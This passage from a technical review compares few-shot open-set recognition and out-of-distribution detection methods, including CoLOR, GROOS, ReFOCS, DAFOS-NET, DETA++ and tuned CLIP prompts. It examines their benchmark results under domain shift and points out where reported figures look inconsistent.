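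A theorem gives conditions under which a simplified version of the method has an AUROC above 90% with high probability while a domain discriminator's is below 50%. It covers linear classifiers with one known class and more features than examples. Chaudhari and colleagues note that the conditions require at least 65,536 unlabelled examples, and together the inequalities imply that at most one in 65,536 can belong to the new class. In the experiments, the new class typically made up around 10% of the unlabelled examples, so the theorem illustrates how a discriminator can fail but does not explain the measured results.

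Those results are strongest on SUN397, a collection of scene photographs. The known classes were kinds of indoor scene, and the shift changed the proportions of their subtypes. Natural landscapes were the new class and made up about 7% of the unlabelled data. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, CoLOR's AUROC was 98% and the discriminator's was 91%. Both scored 100% without the shift, so the shift caused the discriminator's drop. With features from CLIP, a larger model trained on images and captions, CoLOR scored 99% under the shift and the discriminator 96%.

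Landscapes differ a great deal from indoor scenes, and CoLOR's lead was smaller on the other datasets. On CIFAR-100, where the encoders were trained from scratch, it scored 77%, against 76% for the next-best method. On Amazon product reviews, with a shift between positive and negative reviews, it scored 79% against 76%. The reviews did not fully satisfy the separability assumption.

CoLOR handled rare new classes better than the methods it was compared with. On SUN397, it did clearly better when the new class made up less than 20% of the unlabelled data, and the others matched it above about 30%. Below 1%, all the competing methods failed.

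Applying CoLOR to a few-shot task would be difficult. With 25 labelled images, one false alarm is a false-alarm rate of 4%, so there are too few images to check a limit of 1%. Five images of a class also show little of its rarer forms, and CoLOR would be likely to flag any missing form as new.

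## Transfer experiments: training on one kind of data and rejecting on another

Nearly all the few-shot results so far come from encoders trained on other classes of the test dataset. A scientist with a new kind of image rarely has that option and usually uses an encoder trained on everyday photographs. Rejection can then fail because of the encoder, the prototypes or the score, and transfer experiments give some idea of which one caused the failure.

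### Five rejection rules on six datasets

Kvinge and colleagues trained their five rejection rules, each with its own ResNet-18 encoder, on simulated tasks made from ImageNet photographs. They then tested the rules on held-out ImageNet classes and on five other datasets: CIFAR-100, the handwritten characters of Omniglot, aircraft models, textures and fruits. Every task had five known classes with five labelled images each, 40 known queries and 40 unknown ones. The table gives AUROC in per cent, with margins that seem to reflect variation between training runs.

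| Test dataset | MinDist | LCBO | Background detection | GROOS | Centered GROOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 95.0 ± 0.1 | 92.6 ± 0.1 | 93.6 ± 0.1 | 95.7 ± 0.1 | 95.0 ± 0.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.1 ± 0.6 | 76.3 ± 1.0 | 77.5 ± 0.9 | 74.3 ± 3.0 | 80.6 ± 0.8 |
| Omniglot | 85.5 ± 0.7 | 68.5 ± 1.6 | 58.6 ± 1.9 | 74.6 ± 1.4 | 82.1 ± 0.5 |
| Aircraft | 59.4 ± 0.3 | 54.7 ± 0.5 | 58.4 ± 0.4 | 53.8 ± 0.3 | 61.8 ± 4.7 |
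| Textures | 72.7 ± 0.8 | 65.3 ± 1.5 | 71.8 ± 0.8 | 75.2 ± 1.0 | 82.3 ± 0.2 |
| Fruits | 95.3 ± 0.4 | 89.0 ± 2.2 | 89.8 ± 1.0 | 91.2 ± 0.8 | 96.2 ± 0.3 |

MinDist, which scores inputs by their distance to the nearest prototype, falls from 95.0% on ImageNet to 59.4% on aircraft, where the best rule reaches only 61.8%. Kvinge and colleagues find the general decline unsurprising, since the data are unlike anything the encoders were trained on.

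The ImageNet row exaggerates the decline, though, because the encoders started from publicly available weights trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The encoders had therefore already seen the "held-out" classes, which were new only to the few-shot training. A small four-layer encoder, which presumably started from scratch, gives a better idea of the starting level. With it, MinDist scored 71.3% on ImageNet, 67.5% on Omniglot and 54.1% on aircraft.

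Keeping the test dataset fixed and changing the training data measures the effect of the shift more cleanly. This is possible for CIFAR-100 and Omniglot because Kvinge and colleagues also trained encoders on other classes of those two datasets. Training on ImageNet instead lowered MinDist from 88.6% to 80.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 99.5% to 85.5% on Omniglot. GROOS, which trains the encoder to arrange the data around a fixed point, lost about twice as much, 16 points on CIFAR-100 and 25 on Omniglot. LCBO, which learns a class boundary, lost 31 points on Omniglot. The shift therefore hurts detection substantially, especially for the rules that learn most from the training data.

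Part of GROOS's drop in performance comes from its score. Centered GROOS, which moves the reference point to the average of the task's own images, did better than GROOS by 5 to 8 points on all five shifted datasets, but slightly worse on ImageNet. A reference point that suits ImageNet is evidently in the wrong place for other data. However, centering requires a batch of queries.

Background detection's AUROC of 58.6% on Omniglot may just be a result of rounding. The softmax output may have rounded to 1 for a large share of the queries, which would give them all the same score. A detector that gives every query the same score gets an AUROC of 50% and, under one common way of computing it, an area under the precision-recall curve of 75%. The area in these runs was 76.6%.

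Centered GROOS scores highest on four of the five shifted datasets, but only its lead on textures is large. On CIFAR-100 it leads MinDist by 0.5 points, which is within the margins. On aircraft it leads by 2.4 points with a margin of 4.7. That margin may be a misprint, since the corresponding margin for the precision-recall curve is 0.4. Either way, a lead of 2.4 points over a rule that scores 59.4% is of little practical use.

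The experiment contains no far unknowns. An encoder that cannot tell two aircraft models apart might still easily reject a photograph of a dog, though a narrowly trained encoder might not if it has undergone the domain-sensitivity collapse that Yang and colleagues describe.

### Why aircraft are harder than handwriting

In the table, visual distance from the training data does not determine how well rejection works. Omniglot's black strokes on a white background look nothing like photographs, and Kvinge and colleagues call it probably the least similar dataset to ImageNet. MinDist still scores 26 points higher on Omniglot than on the aircraft dataset, which consists of ordinary photographs of objects that ImageNet also contains. Fruits scores slightly above ImageNet itself.

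How finely the classes differ explains the order better. The fruit images are video frames of single fruits turning in front of a white background, so images of one class are nearly identical and colour alone separates many of the classes. Telling these fruits apart therefore hardly requires a good encoder. The four-layer encoder scored 96.0% on them but only 71.3% on ImageNet.

Aircraft models, by contrast, may differ in the length of the fuselage or the shape of an engine. ImageNet has a single class for airliners, so training on it doesn't reward an encoder for representing these details and somewhat favors ignoring them. Switching from a ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50 raised MinDist's score to 97.5% on ImageNet but lowered it slightly on aircraft, to 58.5%.

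Fine differences are not hard in themselves, as a set of accuracy figures in Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Few-shot Learning under Dual Noises*, shows. They compare few-shot classifiers built on an encoder trained only on ImageNet with the same classifiers built on an encoder trained on eight datasets together. For a method called URL, the accuracies were:

| Test dataset | Encoder trained on ImageNet only | Encoder trained on eight datasets | Among the eight? |
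|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 49.4% | 88.0% | Yes |
| Fungi | 40.9% | 66.2% | Yes |
| Birds | 71.8% | 80.3% | Yes |
| Omniglot | 79.5% | 94.4% | Yes |
| Traffic signs | 47.3% | 49.8% | No |
| COCO, everyday objects | 52.6% | 54.1% | No |

Once the training data included other aircraft, accuracy on new aircraft models rose by 39 points. The images clearly contain the information needed to classify them, but the ImageNet encoder did not extract it. Accuracy hardly changed on the two datasets left out of the wider training, so the gain did not come from more data alone.

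These figures measure classification among known classes, and rejection might respond differently. They fit the earlier result for birds, where rejection worked about as well as on varied objects when the encoder had trained on other birds. A dataset is hard when its classes differ in ways that the encoder didn't learn to represent in training. Visual distance and fine class differences can both make this more likely, but neither determines it. These experiments can't separate the two effects, because none kept the images the same while regrouping them into broader or narrower classes.

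This also weakens Kvinge and colleagues' tentative recommendation to use Centered GROOS under a mild shift and MinDist under a strong one. Omniglot is their only example of a strong shift, and it differs from the other datasets in much more than its distance from ImageNet.

### How much of the failure lies in the encoder

Boudiaf and colleagues compared methods in five scenarios. In two, the training and test classes came from the same dataset, either mini-ImageNet or tiered-ImageNet. In the other three, the encoder was trained on tiered-ImageNet and tested on birds, aircraft or fungi. They chose the settings for every method using mini-ImageNet and kept them fixed throughout, as a user with no validation data for the new domain would have to.

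Across the five scenarios, a plain prototype classifier with nearest-neighbour distance did better than all the specialised open-set methods that judge one query at a time. One would expect this if those methods' small lead within a dataset came from simulated unknowns that resembled the real ones. OSLO, which uses the whole batch and gives suspected unknowns less weight, rejected unknowns best under shift as well.

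Boudiaf and colleagues also applied their clustering measure to larger encoders. It uses the exact centre of each class, so it leaves the prototypes' error out altogether. Expressed as the AUROC for a single known class, the results were:

| Encoder and its training data | Classes used in training | New classes | Source of the new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-12, mini-ImageNet | 99.1% | 94.4% | mini-ImageNet |
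| ResNet-12, tiered-ImageNet | 99.2% | 95.6% | tiered-ImageNet |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 99.9% | 81.9% | Aircraft |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 99.7% | 78.4% | Aircraft |
| MLP-Mixer, ImageNet | 99.7% | 82.7% | Aircraft |

The three encoders tested on aircraft are larger than the ResNet-12 and separate their own training classes better, but they do far worse on aircraft than the ResNet-12 does on new ImageNet classes.

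A rough model extends these figures to a task with five known classes. Suppose that all the distances are independent and normally distributed, with the same spread. Compare the five distances of a known query with the five of an unknown one. Only one of the ten is a distance to the query's own class. If p is the probability that this one is the smallest of all, the known query looks more familiar with probability

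p + (4/9)(1 − p)

because otherwise the smallest distance is equally likely to be any of the other nine, and four of those belong to the known query. For the aircraft encoders, this gives an AUROC of about 65% to 70%, even though the class centres are exact.

For the ResNet-50, the estimate is 65%, while Kvinge and colleagues measured 58.5% with another ResNet-50 and prototypes averaged from five images. The two encoders were trained differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that perfect prototypes would add several points on aircraft and still leave rejection poor. Most of the failure on aircraft comes from the encoder, or at least from the limits of using plain distance on its features.

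OSLO's results under shift also suggest that a batch of queries is most useful when the features already group the images by class. OSLO's weighting of the queries brought the prototypes closer to the true class centres in every scenario, but under shift this did not make the class assignments more accurate. Replacing the encoder made more of a difference. On one-shot fungi tasks, OSLO with a large vision transformer reached an accuracy of 79% and an AUROC of 81%. Its lead in accuracy over the simple baseline was 9 points with this encoder, compared with 2.7 points with the weakest of the large encoders tested.

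### Clean reference pictures: ReFOCS

Some kinds of object come with an official picture. A photographed traffic sign may be dark, tilted or half hidden, but the highway code contains a clean drawing of it. Nag, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2021), in *Reconstruction guided Meta-learning for Few Shot Open Set Recognition*, use such pictures, which they call exemplars, to decide whether a query belongs to a known class. Their method, ReFOCS, works as follows:

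1. An encoder turns the photograph into a feature vector z, and a decoder tries to draw the exemplar of its class from z.
2. The method compares the drawing, pixel by pixel, with the exemplar of each known class. A known query should match one of them closely, and an unknown query should match none.
3. It divides z by the distance from z to the nearest prototype. This makes the vector long for queries close to a known class and short for the rest.
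4. A small network takes the pixel errors, the rescaled vector and the class probabilities, and outputs the probability that the query is unknown.

ReFOCS trains all its parts together on tasks with simulated unknowns, so it needs a large labelled training set as well as an exemplar for each class. If a class has no official picture, ReFOCS uses the labelled image nearest to the class average as the exemplar, which in a one-shot task is the only labelled image.

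Nag and colleagues trained on German traffic signs and tested on either other German signs or Chinese ones. At five shots, the AUROC figures were:

| Method | German signs | Chinese signs |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes with softmax probability | 70.7% | 62.1% |
| OpenMax | 86.7% | 68.8% |
| PEELER | 91.0% | 73.3% |
| ReFOCS, estimated exemplars | 94.7% | 79.5% |
| ReFOCS, official exemplars | 94.8% | 85.3% |

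Official exemplars make almost no difference on German signs but add nearly six points on Chinese ones. In one-shot tasks, they add seven points on Chinese signs and lose one on German signs. The encoder still distinguishes the known Chinese signs fairly well, with 83% accuracy at five shots, so the representation of each class seems to be an important part of the failure here. Each exemplar is a clean drawing that provides information missing from five poor photographs, but it is also an extra labelled picture that the rival methods did not have. The shift is probably mild, because China and Germany both use round speed-limit signs with a red rim.

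The baselines leave out plain distance to the nearest prototype, as in several earlier comparisons. This matters because ReFOCS receives that distance in step 3. Nag and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Without exemplars, its AUROC on Chinese signs fell from 85.3% to 72.5%. They attribute the drop to the missing exemplars, but that version also used the raw vector instead of the rescaled one, so it lost the distance information too. Removing only the rescaling gave 78.6%, which suggests that the exemplars and the distance each account for roughly half of the gain.

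For logos, distance seems to matter more. Nag and colleagues trained on one collection of brand logos and tested one-shot tasks on another. The full method reached 73.0%, which fell to 56.7% without the rescaling and to 50.0%, or chance, when the exemplars were removed as well. Another variant shows how noisy these comparisons are. It replaces the paper's weighted prototypes with ordinary averages, which should change nothing in a one-shot task because the single image gets all the weight either way. It still scored 2.2 points lower in accuracy and 0.9 points lower in AUROC.

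On a third collection of logos, ReFOCS reached an AUROC of 58.4% and PEELER 56.3%, each with a confidence interval of about ±2 points. Accuracy on the known logos was 42%, compared with 20% for guessing. An encoder that confuses known classes with each other this often is unlikely to separate them from unknown ones. Official exemplars raised the AUROC by only one point.

### Adapting to the new domain: DAFOS-NET

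A user may have a few labelled images from the new domain, but of classes outside the task. *Domain Adaptive Few-Shot Open-Set Learning* (Pal, More and colleagues, 2023) introduces DAFOS-NET for this case. It trains on a large labelled set from a source domain, such as photographs, and a sparsely labelled set from the target domain, such as clip art. The test uses new classes from the target domain, some treated as known and others as unknown.

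In each training round, DAFOS-NET picks known classes and simulated unknown classes from both domains. Because the target domain has few real feature vectors, two generative networks produce more. The network for known classes starts from random noise with a small spread, to stay close to the real examples, while the one for unknown classes uses a wide spread to cover more of the space. To bring the domains together, the method rescales the prototypes with separate settings for each domain and trains the average source and target prototypes to coincide. Another loss term pushes unknown examples away from the prototypes. Finally, a small network classifies each query as known or unknown from its distances to the prototypes.

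DAFOS-NET's reported AUROC is still low. Across five pairs of domains, it ranges from 50.2% to 57.3% with one shot and from 56.1% to 60.7% with five. DAFOS-NET was hardly better than chance in the one-shot tasks from mini-ImageNet to birds and from photographs to clip art in a collection of household and office objects.

DAFOS-NET's large lead over other methods is impossible to interpret, because the others scored far below chance. On the household and office objects at one shot, PEELER had an AUROC of 16.2%. Reversing its scores would give 83.8%, much better than DAFOS-NET's 50.5%. A detector that had learned nothing useful would score around 50%, so figures this low suggest reversed labels or some other fault in the evaluation. PEELER's accuracy of 14.6% on five classes is also below the 20% expected from guessing. That could happen if the evaluation counted rejected known queries as errors,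 but this would not explain the AUROC.

The comparisons between versions of DAFOS-NET may be more informative, if the same fault does not affect them. Pal and colleagues added the parts of the loss one at a time on a larger collection of photographs and clip art, with five shots. With only the part that makes each class compact, AUROC was 41.6%. Adding the part that pushes unknowns away raised it to 56.3%. Aligning the two domains added only 2.0 points to AUROC, although it raised accuracy by 4.7 points. Alignment may help the classifier to recognise clip art without helping it much to detect unknown clip art. AUROC figures this close to chance can't show whether the encoder, the prototypes or the final network is mainly responsible.

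### Contaminated support sets: DETA++

Apart from one test of HyperMix, the experiments so far assume that every labelled example is correct. With an unfamiliar kind of data, even the person labelling may make mistakes. If a share c of a class's support images really belong to some other class, the prototype moves that fraction of the way towards the other class's centre. In the round-cloud model, suppose the centres are a squared distance Δ apart. Queries from the right class then have c²Δ added to their mean squared distance from the prototype, and queries from the wrong one have (1 − c)²Δ added. The difference between them is

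(1 − c)²Δ − c²Δ = (1 − 2c)Δ

When three in ten images are wrong, only 40% of the original difference remains, and when five in ten are wrong, none remains. Adding labels does not help if the share of wrong ones stays the same.

Zhang and colleagues designed DETA++ to find the bad examples using only the support set. It crops small regions from each labelled image and compares their features. A region gets a high weight if it resembles regions from other images of its class more than regions from other classes. Background and mislabelled objects should get low weights. The method averages the weights within each image and excludes images with a low average from the prototypes.

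DETA++ then adapts the network to the task in 40 training steps. Training pulls high-weight regions towards their prototype and teaches the network to spread its predictions for low-weight regions evenly over the known classes, much as PEELER does with simulated unknowns. DETA++ therefore needs only a pretrained network and the support set, but the support set must contain several examples per class, because a single image has no others of its class to be compared with.

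Zhang and colleagues replaced between 10% and 70% of the support images with images from other classes, using ten examples per class. The datasets were the same ten as in the URL comparison, and the accuracies below are averages over those datasets and six pretrained networks:

| Share of wrong images | Ordinary adaptation | With DETA++ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.1% | 81.7% |
| 10% | 73.1% | 77.2% |
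| 30% | 67.6% | 72.1% |
| 50% | 56.1% | 60.6% |
| 70% | 38.3% | 43.1% |

DETA++ improves accuracy at every contamination level, by 3.7 points with no wrong images and by 4.9 points when 70% are wrong. Most of the gain is therefore present with clean labels, and the method seems to work mainly by ignoring cluttered backgrounds. Accuracy falls almost as steeply with contamination as it does without DETA++, so the method repairs only a little of the direct damage to the prototypes.

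A separate experiment tested rejection, without contaminated labels or an unusual domain. It used CLIP, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the known classes, 16 labelled photographs per class, and unknowns from five other image collections. DETA++ lowered the average FPR95 from 39.5% to 30.9% and raised AUROC from 90.9% to 92.9%. These are good results, but they provide little evidence about rejection when the data is unfamiliar to the encoder.

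The same paper's accuracy figures do suggest that adapting an encoder to a support set can partly correct its weaknesses. TSA, which Zhang and colleagues used as the basis for one version of DETA++, adds small trainable modules to several layers of the network and fits them to the support set. Starting from the ImageNet encoder, it reached 72.2% on aircraft, compared with 49.4% for URL, and 82.5% on traffic signs, compared with 47.3% for URL. The tasks vary in size, and many have more labelled images than a five-way, five-shot task. Zhang and colleagues did not measure rejection on the adapted encoders. Better accuracy on the known classes would probably help, but training on those classes alone does not directly train the encoder to separate them from a class it has never seen.

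## Experiments with large pretrained models adapted from a few examples

An encoder trained on hundreds of millions of varied images should encounter fewer unfamiliar tasks than one trained only on ImageNet. Most recent work on rejection with few labels builds on one such model, CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. CLIP can also use the names of the known classes, which most of the methods so far do not use.

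### Classifying and rejecting with class names

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that share one feature space. Training pulled the features of each image towards those of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify dog breeds, a user encodes one short text, or prompt, per breed, such as "a photo of a pug", and these text features take the place of prototypes. If sₖ is the cosine similarity between an image and the text for class k, then

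p(class k) = exp(sₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

The constant τ is the temperature, and a small value makes the probabilities more extreme. The method is "zero-shot" because it requires no labelled images.

Maximum concept matching (MCM; Yifei Ming and others, 2022) rejects an image when the largest of these probabilities is low. For classification, τ is usually about 0.01, but *LoCoOp* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) computes MCM with τ = 1, which can change which image scores higher. Suppose there are five class names. A known dog has a similarity of 0.30 to its own breed, 0.29 to a related breed and 0.20 to the other three. An unknown image has a similarity of 0.24 to one name and 0.20 to the rest. At τ = 0.01, the known dog scores only 0.73 and the unknown image 0.93, because the dog has a close runner-up. At τ = 1, the known dog correctly scores higher, with 0.213 against 0.206.

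The high temperature changes what the score measures. With K classes and similarities that differ little, it is approximately

MCM ≈ (1/K) exp(largest similarity − average similarity)

so a close runner-up hardly matters. Like other softmax scores, MCM still ignores how well the image matches the class list as a whole. A variant called GL-MCM adds the best match between any region of the image and any class name. This helps when a known object shares the picture with other things.

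### What "few-shot" means in this literature

The standard test treats all 1,000 ImageNet classes as known and draws unknown images from four other datasets: iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures. Researchers tune CLIP on one to sixteen labelled images per class, so a "one-shot" experiment uses 1,000 labelled images and a 16-shot experiment uses 16,000, compared with 25 in a five-way, five-shot task.

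The class list is also fixed. The methods tune the model once for ImageNet and test it on ImageNet, whereas the few-shot classifiers in the earlier sections receive new classes in every task. A good result here shows that a little labelled data can adapt a large model to a long list of classes, but not that five images of each of five new species would be enough.

*Unknown Text Learning for CLIP-Based Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition* (Ma et al., 2025) is closer to the earlier task format. Its method learns a text for an extra "unknown" class without any unknown images. During training, it gives that class a small constant share of each known image's label, so the text becomes a poor but possible match for all of these images.

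### Tuning prompts to reject unknowns

Fine-tuning all of CLIP on so few images could damage its features, so most methods adjust only the prompt. CoOp, the usual starting point, replaces the words "a photo of a" with 16 vectors learned from the labelled images and keeps both encoders frozen. Miyai and colleagues found that CoOp detects unknowns poorly. They attribute this to CoOp pulling the text features towards everything in the training images, including the background. An unknown object against a familiar background can then look known.

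Their own method, LoCoOp, turns the backgrounds into stand-ins for unknowns:

1. CLIP provides features for each of 14 × 14 regions in a labelled image.
2. The method compares each region with all 1,000 class names. If the image's true class isn't among the 200 best matches, the region counts as irrelevant.
3. Training raises the probability of the true class for the whole image and spreads the predictions for irrelevant regions evenly over the classes.

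The last step applies PEELER's entropy loss to patches of sky and grass instead of pictures of other classes. The cut-off of 200 has to suit the number of known classes. With only five, the true class would always be among the top 200, so the method would find no irrelevant regions.

Local-Prompt (2025) uses random crops of the training images as stand-ins for outliers. *Adaptive Multi-prompt Contrastive Network for Few-shot Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Easwaran and Genest, 2025) introduces AMCN, which uses text instead. It has 50 outlier prompts with class names borrowed from other datasets, and 50 more whose names are adjusted during training. Training pulls images of known classes towards the prompts for their own class and away from all the outlier prompts.

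AMCN also sets a separate threshold for each class, because some classes vary more than others. On iNaturalist, this raised the one-shot AUROC from 93.8% to 96.2%. The threshold depends on the standard deviation of the scores for a class's labelled images, and the printed formula divides by the number of images minus one. With a single image, this gives zero divided by zero, so the formula as printed can't apply to the one-shot results.

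A fourth method tries to prevent tuning from doing harm. GOOD, by Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, adds a penalty to LoCoOp for moving the class scores away from those of untuned CLIP:

loss = (1 − u) · LoCoOp loss + λu · average |tuned score − original score|

Here u is untuned CLIP's confidence in its prediction. The tuned model has to stay close to untuned CLIP where u is high, and the training images have more influence elsewhere.

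These are the averages over the four collections of unknowns. CoOp, LoCoOp and GOOD use the GL-MCM score:

| Method | Labelled images per class | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0 | 90.8% | 42.8% |
| GL-MCM | 0 | 90.8% | 35.5% |
| CoOp | 1 | 90.3% | 36.6% |
| LoCoOp | 1 | 92.1% | 33.5% |
| GOOD | 1 | 92.0% | 31.2% |
| AMCN | 1 | 93.4% | 28.5% |
| CoOp | 16 | 91.8% | 30.7% |
| LoCoOp | 16 | 93.5% | 28.7% |
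| GOOD | 16 | 92.9% | 28.8% |
| AMCN | 8 | 95.0% | 28.0% |

The AMCN rows are averages of the paper's figures for the four collections. The averages printed in the paper don't match those figures and are about a point lower in AUROC.

LoCoOp, trained on 16,000 labelled images, scores less than three AUROC points higher than a method that uses only class names. Most of the unknown images in this comparison are easy to detect, since textures and landscapes have little in common with most ImageNet classes.

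Li and colleagues also tested GOOD and LoCoOp on harder unknowns, where LoCoOp did worse than no tuning. Its AUROC averaged 81.6% over five tests, compared with 85.4% for untuned MCM. On NINCO, a collection of unknown classes whose images people checked by hand to make sure they contain no ImageNet objects, tuning lowered AUROC from 74.1% to 69.2%. The backgrounds LoCoOp uses in training are evidently poor substitutes for unknown objects that resemble the known ones.

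GOOD averaged 85.3%, so it avoided the damage but did not improve on untuned CLIP. In the three tests with all of ImageNet as the known classes, its AUROC matched MCM's to two decimal places. That is hard to reconcile with the standard test, where GOOD did change the results with the same known classes.

### Learning from the stream of test images

The best results on the standard test come from two 2026 methods that use no labelled images and learn from the queries instead, much as OSLO does. Test-time textual learning, or TTL, by Ye, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *TTL*, processes images in batches of 64:

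1. MCM scores each image, and a threshold splits the scores into two groups that vary as little as possible internally. The low group becomes provisionally unknown.
2. The method keeps 1,000 outlier prompts, which start out as copies of the prompts for the known classes. Training adjusts their opening words so that they match the provisionally unknown images.
3. A second split separates the confident unknowns from the doubtful ones, many of which are really known. Training pushes the prompts away from the doubtful group.
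4. A memory stores up to 2,048 of the learned text features, favouring those least similar to the known classes. An image's final score goes down if it resembles any of them.

TTL raised AUROC from MCM's 90.8% to 97.3% and cut FPR95 from 42.8% to 12.5%. In the same comparison, the few-shot methods LoCoOp and Local-Prompt reached AUROCs of 93.5% and 93.7%. TTL's AUROC was 95.6% without the third step and 94.0% without the memory. When Ye and colleagues stopped the updates after 1,280 images, FPR95 was only 14.2%, so the method doesn't need a very long stream.

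Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection*, question the use of text features as prototypes. They prove that the best prototypes for a set of images are weighted combinations of the images' own features. Call the space of all such combinations S. If r is the text feature for a class, w is the best prototype, both have length one, and P projects onto S, then

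‖r − w‖² = 2 − 2r·w ≥ 2(1 − ‖Pr‖)

So if any part of the text feature lies outside S, it can't equal the best prototype, however well one words the prompt.

The theorem is a weak argument against text prototypes, though. The part of r outside S is perpendicular to the features of every image in the set, so it adds nothing to any image's similarity score. With many thousands of images, the features usually span the whole space, which makes the bound zero. Text features can still point in a poor direction within S, but only experiments can show how much that hurts performance.

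The method uses the text features of the 1,000 known classes and 10,000 other words as its starting prototypes. The other words come from NegLabel, an earlier detector that picks dictionary words unlike any known class and measures how much of the softmax probability goes to the known class names. When NegLabel gives an incoming image at least a 95% probability of being known, the method adjusts the known-class prototypes to fit it better. If the probability is 5% or less, it adjusts the other prototypes instead. It ignores the images in between.

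This raised NegLabel's AUROC from 94.2% to 97.8%. The gain was larger on near unknowns, where most earlier methods had struggled:

| Method | Near unknowns | Far unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 60.1% | 84.8% |
| NegLabel | 75.2% | 94.9% |
| AdaNeg with NegLabel | 76.7% | 96.4% |
| Hu and colleagues' method | 85.8% | 97.7% |

AdaNeg, a 2024 method, also updates its outlier prototypes during testing. Even the best figure for near unknowns corresponds to an FPR95 of 52.9%, so the classifier accepts about half of the inputs from new classes. Baseline results also vary between papers. The GOOD paper's figures for MCM on the same two collections of near unknowns average 69.3%, nine points higher than in this table.

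Both papers report results for one collection of unknowns at a time, so the unknowns in a stream presumably have much in common, which makes them easier to learn. OSLO became worse at rejecting unknowns when they came from many more classes.

### Tests that vary the shift

An early benchmark, *Towards Few-shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2023), compared four ways of tuning large image encoders, without text, on 2 to 16 images per class. With two images per ImageNet class and the energy score, fine-tuning the whole network gave a much lower AUROC (69.1%) than training only the final layer (87.6%) or adding small trainable parts to a frozen network (85% to 87%). With the full training set, all four methods scored between 90% and 92%.

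So two images per class can seriously damage an encoder if every weight can change. Dong and colleagues improved the results by combining the tuned features with the original ones. They also found that no score was best in every test. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, later reached a similar conclusion for classifiers with full training sets. In their tests, the best scores depended on how far the unknowns were from the known classes and how tightly the network had clustered its training data. They could predict a shortlist of good scores for a new network from the clustering alone, without any unknown examples.

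The broadest test of tuned CLIP models under shift is by Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*. It has three parts:

- ImageNet-X splits ImageNet into 500 known and 500 unknown classes. The split runs through groups of closely related classes, so Dalmatians are known and Great Pyrenees are unknown.
- ImageNet-FS-X adds new photographs, artistic renditions and corrupted images. The changes apply to known and unknown classes alike, so a changed appearance doesn't give the unknowns away.
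- Wilds-FS-X uses photographs from wildlife cameras, with 91 known species, and satellite images, with 31 known types of building or land use. Some of the test images come from new camera locations or later years.

Noda and colleagues compared nine methods, five of which are listed below with their AUROC in per cent. MCM and NegLabel use no labelled images, and the others use 16 per class. NegPrompt learns prompts that describe what a class is not. "Common unknowns" are far from the known classes, much like the unknowns in the standard test.

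| Method | Common unknowns | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X | Wildlife cameras | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.5 | 74.3 | 68.8 | 76.4 | 52.8 |
| NegLabel | 94.8 | 72.2 | 68.5 | 78.7 | 53.7 |
| CoOp | 92.4 | 76.6 | 69.4 | 71.4 | 56.4 |
| LoCoOp | 93.5 | 73.7 | 68.4 | 65.5 | 56.0 |
| NegPrompt | 92.7 | 81.0 | 75.1 | 57.6 | 56.3 |

No method is best on every benchmark. NegPrompt is the best of the nine methods on both ImageNet splits but the worst on wildlife. NegLabel is the best on wildlife and on the common unknowns but worse than MCM on the ImageNet splits.

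Changes in appearance lowered every method's AUROC by 4 to 7 points. Noda and colleagues report that few-shot methods lost more than zero-shot ones, and suggest that tuning makes a model depend on the appearance of its training images. But the average losses were close, at 5.9 points for the few-shot methods and 5.3 for the zero-shot ones, and the largest single drop was in a zero-shot method.

On the wildlife images, tuning improved classification accuracy but worsened out-of-distribution detection. Untuned CLIP named the species correctly in 8% of the images from familiar camera locations, and tuning with LoCoOp raised this to 45%. But LoCoOp's AUROC was 65.5%, seven points below the same score without tuning. Noda and colleagues think that training on the known species makes it harder for the model to detect small differences between them and unknown species.

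Backgrounds may be another reason. The unknowns here include frames with no animal. If tuning ties a species to the places where cameras photographed it, as Miyai and colleagues believe CoOp does, an empty clearing will look like a known animal to the model. Empty frames could also explain why untuned CLIP does fairly well at rejection despite hardly recognising any species, since it only has to detect whether there is an animal in the picture.

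On satellite images, tuning raised accuracy from 20% to 38%, but none of the nine methods exceeded an AUROC of 56.4%. This is about as poor as the ImageNet encoders' results on aircraft models, although CLIP was trained on several hundred times as many images.

The 2026 results of Hu and colleagues on variants of ImageNet look much better. Their method's average AUROC was 97.8% on ordinary ImageNet. When they replaced the known images, it was 96.2% with ImageNet-A (photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong), 98.4% with ImageNet-S (sketches) and 98.9% with ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions).

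But the unknowns in this test were still photographs from the four standard collections. When every known image is a sketch and every unknown one is a photograph, the difference in appearance makes them easier to separate. ImageNet-A is the fairer test because its images are also photographs. NegLabel fell from 94.2% to 87.9% on it, while the method of Hu and colleagues lost less than two points, which is a real improvement. These papers include no tests of the stream-based methods on ImageNet-FS-X, where the unknowns change in the same way as the known images.

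### Language models and unseen text classes

A language model can do few-shot classification without tuning. Its prompt contains the labelled examples and an instruction to answer "none of these" when no class fits. *Few-Shot Open-Set Classification via Reasoning-Aware Decomposition* (Singh and Yannakoudakis, 2025) tested how well small models, with 2 to 13 billion parameters, do this. The models had to label names in text as, for example, a person or an animal. Each prompt contained eight examples from each of four classes, and the test items came from ten classes.

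With the real class names, all four models did well. When Singh and Yannakoudakis replaced the names with letters such as A and B, performance dropped substantially, especially on the unseen classes. The models had apparently been relying more on what they already knew about the word "animal" than on the examples. Even these results are optimistic, because the scoring counted any answer outside the four classes as a correct rejection. A model that labelled a city "Location" got full credit for rejecting it, although it had ignored the instruction.

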